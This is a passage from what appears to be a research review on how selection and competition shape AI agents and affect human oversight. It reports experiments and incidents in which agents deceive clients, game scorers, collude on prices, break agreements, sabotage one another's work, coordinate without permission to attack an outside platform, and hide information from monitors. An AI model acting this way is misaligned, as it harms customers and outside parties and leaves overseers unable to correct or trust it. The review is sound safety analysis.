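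This possible bias makes it less certain how much selection improved accuracy. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the market with fines and by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection, so rewriting alone might explain up to half of the improvement. It probably explains less, because the experimenters replaced about 50 agents in each neutral run but only about 19 in each run with fines. The collapse in the token market is better supported, because accuracy there ended 57 points below the neutral condition even though any such bias would have raised it.

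The finding is still about one model and one kind of task. After a pilot, Pilgrim and colleagues also adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds.

### Whether better breeding would have prevented it

The experimenters built copying and bankruptcy into the markets, so their results don't show that AI agents will face such selection elsewhere. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless answers that evolved to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes. The answers were selfish in the evolutionary sense, since a real customer would have paid for wrong answers. They weren't selfish in the everyday sense, because no agent tried to mislead anyone, take a rival's money or avoid removal.

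Boudry and Friederich could reply that the experimenters simply bred the agents badly. Few customers would keep paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. The experimenters could also have selected for accuracy, as they did successfully in the market with fines.

The final averages suggest roughly how large the fines would have to be in a market that also charged for tokens. Agents from the market with fines wrote 283 more tokens per question than agents from the token market, but made 84 fewer errors per 100 questions. They would earn more only if each error cost at least 337 units. If customers caught only one error in four, each fine would have to be about 1,350 units, more than an agent's starting balance.

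The result therefore supports part of each side's case. People set the rules for survival and still got a trait they hadn't asked for, much as farmers sometimes bred poisonous potatoes. But they could have prevented it by measuring accuracy and rewarding it. Most real AI systems limit or charge for tokens, and Pilgrim and colleagues point out that customers can't or don't check the results of some tasks. A similar decline would be easiest to miss in those markets.

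### Cooperation over ten generations

Selection doesn't always favour agents that keep everything for themselves. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. The richer half survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

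No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how recipients had treated others, so an agent could benefit from being generous only through indirect reciprocity. An agent could still gain by accepting gifts and giving nothing, unless others refused to help it.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative and developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish freeloaders. GPT-4o agents became less trusting and cooperated less, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable improvement. Groups using the same model also developed differently from run to run. These models are now long out of date, but the differences between them show that the same rule for survival can have very different results depending on the starting model.

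It is less clear how much of the change came from selection. The agents knew that the best performers would survive, and new agents could reason about the strategies they read. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the design can't rule out a bias in how agents wrote new strategies. A neutral condition, with survivors chosen at random, would have helped separate this bias from the effect of selection.

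### When selection favours a mixture

A strategy that works for one agent can be disastrous for a population. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only agents that complete the task leave copies. In the other 20%, only agents that follow the rule do. Every agent in a generation faces the same conditions, but none knows them in advance.

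An agent that always completes the task has the best chance of success in any one generation. But a lineage made up only of these agents dies out the first time conduct matters, so it has an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its agents complete the task and 20% follow the rule. Its long-run growth per generation is about 21% higher than that of a lineage that splits its agents equally between the two.

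The model depends on all the agents facing the same outcome. That would be unusual if each customer judged its own agent, but a developer that withdraws an AI model after a scandal can eliminate every copy at once. Even so, the result is only partly reassuring, because most agents in the favoured lineage still prioritise the task over the rule, and selection removes rule-breaking completely only when the environment never rewards it.

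Brennan and colleagues also consider agents that learn from experience. With enough experience, these agents come to balance completing tasks against following rules in the way people reward. Later training that rewards only completed tasks can undo this balance. If the agents remember all their experience, more time learning from people makes the balance slower to undo, but agents with limited memory are more vulnerable. The experiments use small neural networks, so they don't show how quickly a deployed language model would lose this balance.

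### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied adaptation, although it describes this as evolution. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents competed for a client's contract. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, costs and schedule. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based only on what the bidders said. It separately checked their claims against the private descriptions. After bidding, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

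All six models in the experiment won contracts more often after rewriting their instructions. When the original instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 48% and Qwen3-Max's from 8% to 44%. Their private descriptions hadn't changed, so they had become better at winning contracts but not at the work.

However, the agents were already deceptive before rewriting. The six models had made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, and this rose only to between 90% and 98%. Deception also became more frequent within sessions, with the share of GPT-5's turns that contained deception, for example, rising from 64% to 78%. But the agents may have won more contracts mainly because they had learned to write more persuasive bids. In single-round tests without rewriting, agents deceived more often when they were allowed to, but this made little difference to how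 often they won.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to favour honest strategies when rewriting their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract, but the auditor still counted more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without this guidance. The guided agents deceived in a smaller share of their turns, but they weren't honest bidders, so these wins don't show that honesty can succeed.

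Deceptive strategies also worked better in new settings. When agents reused instructions from one scenario in nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every time if the experimenters had encouraged deception. Qwen won 67% of the time if they had encouraged honesty instead, which was still far better than the 11% to 22% for agents that hadn't rewritten their instructions.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and there was no population in which strategies could spread. A proper test would introduce a few honest bidders into a population of deceivers and see whether honesty became more common. It would also need clients that could remember who had misled them. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation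 may not fully capture the effects of reputation.

### Models trained to win audiences

Developers can also reward deception without meaning to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write product pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In a variation called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions.

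The experiment used 1,024 examples for training in each setting and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o checked the resulting messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows how often it found each kind before and after training with text feedback.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
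| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the experimenters had told the models to be truthful. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in social media disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell by 29% after the same training.

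Harmful content sometimes increased even when training hardly improved performance. With the simpler training method, Qwen's product pitches won only 50.08% of contests against those of the original model, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The paper's abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% increase in campaign disinformation from a different model, Qwen. Adding a model trained on randomly chosen messages to the comparison would show how much of the change came from rewarding the more popular ones.

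Some of the improvement carried over to real people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56% of the time. A company could therefore have a financial reason to use such training, and its customers might not notice that one additional pitch in every 300 contained a misleading claim.

### Why traits spread during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour in its high-scoring attempts more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why this makes some traits more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that cause a trait to spread. If developers knew which pressure was spreading an unwanted trait, they could change the training instead of penalising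 the behaviour afterwards.

The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work on many kinds of task. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and trying to provide it. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 practice attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be useful in 100 attempts if the developer divides them evenly among 10 kinds, but in only 10 attempts if there are 100 kinds. Reward-seeking could help in all 1,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL*, an essay that explores this idea with a simpler model, finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough.

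The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of training and taught them that the grader would reward one behavior while another authority, such as the users, wanted a different one. Versions from later in training chose the rewarded behavior more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this effect with the open model Olmo 3 but didn't find it. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or on how developers train it.

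Developers can also pass on unwanted traits when they train a new model on examples written by an older "teacher" model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced Gemini's confusion about the date and its willingness to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test largely to its teacher. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed these traits, but leaving out the prompts didn't. A developer could therefore delete the examples that seem responsible for a bad trait and still pass it on.

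### Evidence from working agents

Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment bears most directly on the dispute between natural selection and breeding, because only the makeup of the population could change. Vallinder and Hughes's results are also relevant, but they mix selection with the agents' own reasoning. The bidding and audience experiments better support the argument about competing companies, because a company that rewards sales can end up with a more deceptive model even if its agents never undergo selection.

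Agents in these experiments couldn't copy themselves or seize a rival's computing power, so the results can't show whether selection would favour either behaviour. The experiments were also simulations, in which the experimenters decided what customers could see and how quickly unsuccessful agents disappeared.

A company with thousands of customer-service agents could provide better evidence if it regularly copied the instructions of the agents that closed the most complaints. Researchers would need to know which instructions it copied and why, and check a sample of closed complaints, including those that customers hadn't disputed. For comparison, the company could replace instructions at random in another group of agents, using the same rewriting method. If agents wrongly closed more complaints only where the company copied the top performers, selection would be the likely cause. The researchers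 could also record how long the company took to notice the problem without their help, and whether it then gave up the faster agents.

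## How present AI agents treat one another

Selection takes generations to change a population of agents, but two agents can come into conflict the first time they meet. If scarce resources make AI systems compete, or if capable systems prefer to make deals, signs of this should already appear when agents share a budget, a calendar or a market. Researchers have found sabotage, truces, price-fixing, broken promises, and one large case in which agents risked their own tasks to help one another.

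### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured what happens when people who share a resource each send their own agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing an overnight token budget, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, groups ordering food or booking trips together, and programmers trying to get fixes into a release before a deadline. In each scenario, the study compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team of agents that each served one person. It used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

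In the token scenarios, the budget was always too small for all the jobs. In one, four researchers had 100 million tokens for jobs that needed 288 million. Across these scenarios, an Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other and 7% for teams that could not. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

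Aggression explains little of the gap, even though these agents were competing for tokens. In large teams, most agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also spent tokens on jobs they never finished. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so less than once per run and Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because an agent was setting priorities.

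Some apparent hostility between agents was closer to bad timing. In the group orders and bookings, one person made a specific request, such as for only a side dish. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did, and in 65% to 77% of team runs some agent made a change that contradicted it. Other agents had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent checked out before the message reached it. When the experimenters blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, agents honoured the request in 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when those runs were repeated without the block.

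Separate agents can do better than a coordinator. In 71% of cases at the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients in time and rebooked the patients they displaced. Telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised this to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Opus 5 agents at the clinic also did better when they could share only patient notes and a calendar than when they could also message each other.

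Another difficulty is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests across shared resources to complete eight jobs. Gemini groups completed 5.0 jobs on average. They completed 7.25 when the experimenters gave each agent a different number, but only 5.5 when all nine received the same number. The proportion of agents choosing each resource was nearly the same with either kind of numbering, so the different numbers helped by preventing the agents in a group from all making the same choice. Different numbers didn't help Claude Haiku groups, whose agents chose the same resource in every condition.

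### When agents have clashing instructions

Agents behaved much more harshly when no outcome could satisfy every agent's instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The experimenters did 120 runs with each model, each lasting up to four hours.

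All the models quickly concluded that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. This was conflict in the strict sense, and it shows that running agents on the same model doesn't guarantee cooperation. Hendrycks expects selection to favour helpfulness between copies, but these copies had different instructions, which determined whom they treated as rivals.

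The fights ended differently depending on the model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents apologised in files the others could read, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide. But in some runs with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

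Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which language ran the program best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The losers gave up the program as agreed, although no court could enforce the deal. This resembles Fearon's remedy for a prize that only one party can have. However, the losers had abandoned their users' instructions under a deal that no user had approved.

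### Scarcity and repeated dilemmas

In 2024 Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, which tested whether groups of language models could use a shared resource without exhausting it. CoopEval (2026) compares ways of sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. Paliskara and colleagues point out that such tests measure points scored in a game, not results for an actual user.

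Models differ considerably in these games, as they did in the ten-generation giving game. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) summarises 2025 experiments in which Claude 3.5 cooperated more than the other models tested, even when the instructions framed the game selfishly. In these experiments, an OpenAI reasoning model did well in adversarial games but stopped trusting its partners. In another experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini agents attacked others more than 80% of the time when resources were scarce.

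Similar AI agents can end up betraying one another at the same time. Programs that read each other's code can cooperate on the grounds that their code matches, but Anthropic's agents had no such guarantee when they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Although they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. In another Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a job queue sent it requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs.

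In an experiment, Pasichnyk put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a small grid where they could gather food, move, trade, rest, train or attack. An agent died when its food ran out. Pasichnyk varied how much food each agent used per turn and gave the agents no advice on how to behave.

| Food used per turn | Turns played | Trades | Trades per turn | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 60 | 11 and 12 | about 0.2 | 76 and 85 |
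| 4 | 60 | 12 | 0.2 | 63 |
| 5 | 60 | 29 | 0.5 | 61 |
| 6 | 58 | 16 | 0.3 | 39 |
| 7 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 19 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure, as human performance is said to under the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology. The figures support this only weakly. The harshest game had few trades largely because it ended after 20 turns, and its trades per turn were not far below the peak. Most settings were run only once, so the peak of 29 trades may also be due to chance. The results show more clearly that attacks outnumbered trades in every run, by two to one even at the peak, and that at most four of the 16 agents survived any of these games.

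In a separate run, the agents could reproduce, and half of them chose among the other half's mating proposals. No agent attacked another, and 12 of the 19 agents, including offspring, survived. Pasichnyk attributes the lack of attacks to competition for mates replacing the threat of death. But this version also let agents send messages, used a smaller grid and lasted only 40 turns, so one run can't show which change mattered.

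### Agents that set prices

Firms that sell similar products can compete by cutting prices or earn more by all keeping them high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two agents this choice. Each agent set the price of one product, saw both prices and its own sales after every round, and had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents couldn't communicate, and neither knew that its competitor was an AI system. They soon charged more than the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own price.

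Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Agents set higher prices when the instructions repeated that long-term profit mattered than when they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Agents with the first wording also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To find out whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with warnings about price wars taken from other runs, and resumed it. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The original experiments used GPT-4, and a 2026 revision of the paper found the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

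Each agent served its firm well, and customers paid higher prices as a result. Economists call this tacit collusion because the firms reach those prices without an agreement. This outcome fits the view that capable systems avoid damaging conflicts.

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), GPT-5.2 reviewed the results of markets with two LLM sellers and revised the strategic advice that both sellers shared. After three rounds of revision, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level, but total profit didn't rise significantly. Because the sellers shared advice and the revisions were meant to raise their combined profit, the experiment is more like two shops hiring one consultant than two independent rivals learning to collude.

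Most of these markets contained copies of a single model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed different models in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four developers. If all four sellers colluded by charging the monopoly price of 2.05, each earned 0.20 per round. A seller could raise its own profit to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50 while the others kept theirs at 2.05, which left each of them with 0.08. Lee scores profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Each figure below averages the last 50 of 200 rounds across 20 runs.

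| Sellers | Collusion score | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

GPT's score was negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying and both sides lost, not because it competed. Gemini and Claude colluded more successfully together than either did with its own copies, so agents don't need a shared model to collude. Overall, mixed markets scored 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one seller from each developer came closest to competition, but even that result isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of mixtures Lee tested.

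The colluding sellers also took advantage of one another. Gemini opened with the highest price and tended to keep prices up, while its partners charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. Gemini therefore earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when it shared a market with either.

When agents can talk, collusion becomes explicit. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a similar market with a private channel, and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

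AI agents have made pricing agreements and then broken them. The testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on one street for a simulated year, and let them email one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then charged $2.14. Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

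Telling agents not to collude seems to help less than changing their incentives. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that a warning lowered the prices set by DeepSeek-V3.1 agents but left them above the competitive level. Charging the agents for expected legal damages brought prices close to that level, and adding a seller that set prices at random lowered them further. Lee describes another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which a written ban failed but outside enforcement worked.

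### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents working together without permission occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and within days they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI for the report.

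The agents had little to compete over. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the required way, so many agents were looking for a way to fool the scorer. A method that worked for one agent would work for others, and one agent's pass did not count against another's. The agents were also closely related, since about 95% ran on a single unreleased OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

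The agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and those near the end of their budgets passed on their notes. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which others divided further. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents could put a hold on shared resources or veto one another's plans. When one asked whether it should email a real researcher for access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it.

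Some agents went further and ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left, and the recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. It gave in after another agent argued that its score was already lost, while the information would "save hundreds". Many of these agents believed they would fail anyway, so the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. Another agent deleted its experiment minutes before submitting, because the experiment might have spoiled its result.

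Cooperation on this scale also caused problems. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored holds, and one gave the rest only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message, though one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Deals between AI systems would need this kind of verification on a larger scale.

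Shared self-interest explains more of this than altruism does. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping their peers. Still, the investigators saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found only one clear refusal to take part, and no agent tried to alert a person.

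The investigators didn't examine how training had produced this behaviour, though an OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The model made mistakes, and they warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

The incident is evidence that agents with the same goal can work together against the wishes of the people running them. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will compete with one another.

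### What carries over to more capable systems

Across these cases, the agents' behaviour depended more on whether one agent's success meant another's failure than on whether they shared a model. Copies of Claude sabotaged one another over a programming language, while Claude and Gemini kept prices high together. But almost all the agents took their goals from instructions, so the results provide little evidence about AI systems with lasting goals of their own.

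The games are the least reliable evidence of how agents treat one another. Researchers describe the games in words, so an agent that attacks its neighbour on a grid may only be continuing a familiar kind of story, especially when "attack" is one of only a few moves on offer. Boudry suspects the same of models that deceive. Pasichnyk compares the models' training to a genetic memory of human strategy. The objection is weaker for Anthropic's programming experiment and the Hugging Face incident, where the agents used ordinary software tools and did real damage to each other's work or to an outside company.

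Training may change how agents treat one another before anyone has understood their present behaviour. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that developers would train agents directly for teamwork instead of relying on clever prompts. That should reduce the idleness and crossed messages that Paliskara and colleagues found, but it might also make agents more willing to join their peers in doing something forbidden. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself may also treat a competitor's agent quite differently.

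None of these experiments offered an agent a lasting advantage, such as control of the resources its rivals needed to run. An agent that keeps a truce over a shared program might break one if doing so would let it win every later dispute.

### A test between rival developers' agents

Price games already mix models from different developers, but they offer few ways to help or harm a rival. A more informative test would give two coding agents real tools and 100 hours of shared computing time. In half the runs each agent would need 40 hours, so both could finish, and in the other half each would need 70, so only one could. Some pairs would be copies of one model, and others would come from rival developers. The agents could divide the time, sabotage each other or ask a person for help.

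Experimenters could also falsely tell some agents that they were dealing with a copy of themselves or with a competitor's model. If agents cooperated only when they believed the other was a copy, the cause would be recognition, whereas if real copies cooperated more whatever they believed, the cause would be their similar behaviour. To distinguish harmless deals from collusion, experimenters could reserve some extra hours for an uninvolved third user, since colluding agents could take that user's time to meet both their needs.

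Sabotage in the 70-hour runs would show only that clashing instructions can cause conflict, which Anthropic has already found. Sabotage in the 40-hour runs, where neither agent needed what the other had, would be much stronger evidence that AI systems compete regardless of what their makers intend. If agents from rival developers instead left each other alone in the 40-hour runs and bargained in the 70-hour runs, even with a chance to lock the other out permanently, that would support the case for deals more strongly than any existing experiment does.

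## Whether rivalry among AI systems weakens or protects human oversight

Human oversight is people's ability to see what AI systems do, correct them and stop them. Agents can weaken it without sabotage, by dealing with one another faster or in more complicated ways than people can follow. But rival agents can also watch one another, and some researchers think this would protect people better than human inspectors could.

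### Agents that act faster than people can check

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person can review 30 of them, chosen at random. If ten of the 600 are harmful mistakes, the person has only a 40% chance of catching at least one. To have every action reviewed, the agent's owner would have to hire 20 reviewers or slow the agent to a twentieth of its speed. Either way, the owner would lose business to a rival that skipped the checks. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act on their own to have a competitive advantage over those that wait for people.

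The owner can do better by choosing which actions to review. For example, a filter might put 80% of the harmful actions among the 30 that the person reads, instead of 5%. But oversight then depends on the filter, which will often be another AI system.

Bollinger and colleagues found that people read agents' work less critically once the agents have proved useful. A heavy workload makes this worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how overloaded reviewers start to approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need to judge them. This can go on for a long time before anything goes wrong, so a company may not notice that its oversight has failed.

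Automated stock trading shows how little time people may have to intervene. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Someone who reviews 30 actions an hour would have checked seven or eight in that time. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it.

Extra time doesn't help if people defer to the machine. Hammond and colleagues cite a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which an automated American missile defence system destroyed a British plane, killing the two people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

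The pressure to skip review is weaker when speed matters little. A company whose agent is negotiating a ten-year lease can wait a day for someone to read the contract.

### Messages that people cannot read

Agents that often deal with one another may drift from plain language towards formats that people can't interpret, even if the agents aren't hiding anything. Reid and colleagues call this "legibility collapse". Suppose a message takes 200 tokens in plain English and 20 in a shorthand that two agents have developed. A company that insisted on plain English would pay ten times as much for its agents' messages as a rival that allowed the shorthand.

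The drift of AI agents away from human language is mainly a prediction. Today's agents largely use human language because developers trained their models on human writing, but training them to work more efficiently could change that. Trying to prevent the drift could backfire, because agents rewarded for satisfying a monitor that reads their messages may learn to hide information in ordinary-looking text. Software that paraphrases messages before delivering them blocks many such signals, but not all.

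Even when agents communicate in plain language, a decision that emerges from dozens of exchanges can be hard to follow. No single agent's log contains all the reasoning. If the agents belong to different companies, each company has only its own part of the record, and competitors may have commercial reasons not to share theirs.

### Work that no agent treats as its own

Every agent in a team may do its own job well while none checks the combined result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of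 cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000.

No software could catch 95% of the sepsis cases in the test and stay within a budget of $1,000 per patient. The test included 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The $1,000 budget would pay for only 14 treatments, half the cases, even if the software never made a mistake. The agents therefore had to decide how many sepsis cases to leave untreated to save money.

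The share of cases caught was lower for teams than for single agents, by about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how teams of that model will behave elsewhere.

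In the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the finished software less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. The agents were often keeping to their assigned parts, which is usually what people want them to do.

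The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Gain left after accounting for these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
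| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts without making them test the whole system more often. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work.

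The behaviours may explain less of the gap than the table suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified them from transcripts after being given the result of each run, which could have influenced what it found. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the agents were also on the same side. Agents from rival companies might check the combined result even less, or look harder for each other's mistakes.

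When agents from several companies cause harm together, nobody may be legally responsible. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither an agent's developer nor its user intended the harm or could reasonably have expected it, neither may be liable. Sometimes harm results from many individually reasonable actions, so investigators can't find a decisive mistake. Each company then has little financial reason to check anything beyond its own agents.

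### Systems that are costly to switch off

Suppose regulators suspect that an AI agent handling payments may cause $500 million of damage. If switching it off would cost $1 million, they should do so when the chance of damage is above 0.2%. If thousands of businesses come to rely on the agent and the cost of switching it off rises to $20 million, regulators should wait until the chance is above 4%, even though the agent is no safer.

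In Gruetzemacher's extreme cases, people have depended on AI systems for so long that they have lost survival skills, lost control of infrastructure or can no longer agree on a shutdown. These cases resemble the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Gruetzemacher also argues that officials are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they expect the damage from it to be manageable. Backup food and power supplies could therefore make it easier to stop a dangerous system.

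Rivalry can push companies into depending on AI, but it can also give them alternatives. If five suppliers offer similar payment agents, customers can switch when regulators stop one. Switching won't help if all five agents run on the same faulty model. Hammond and colleagues think a small number of similar models will probably power many agents.

Agents also increasingly depend on one another's work. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute which found that the share of agents' online tools showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If people withdraw a coding agent, other agents may keep using the tools it wrote, with nobody left to maintain them.

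### Systems that outlast attempts to stop them

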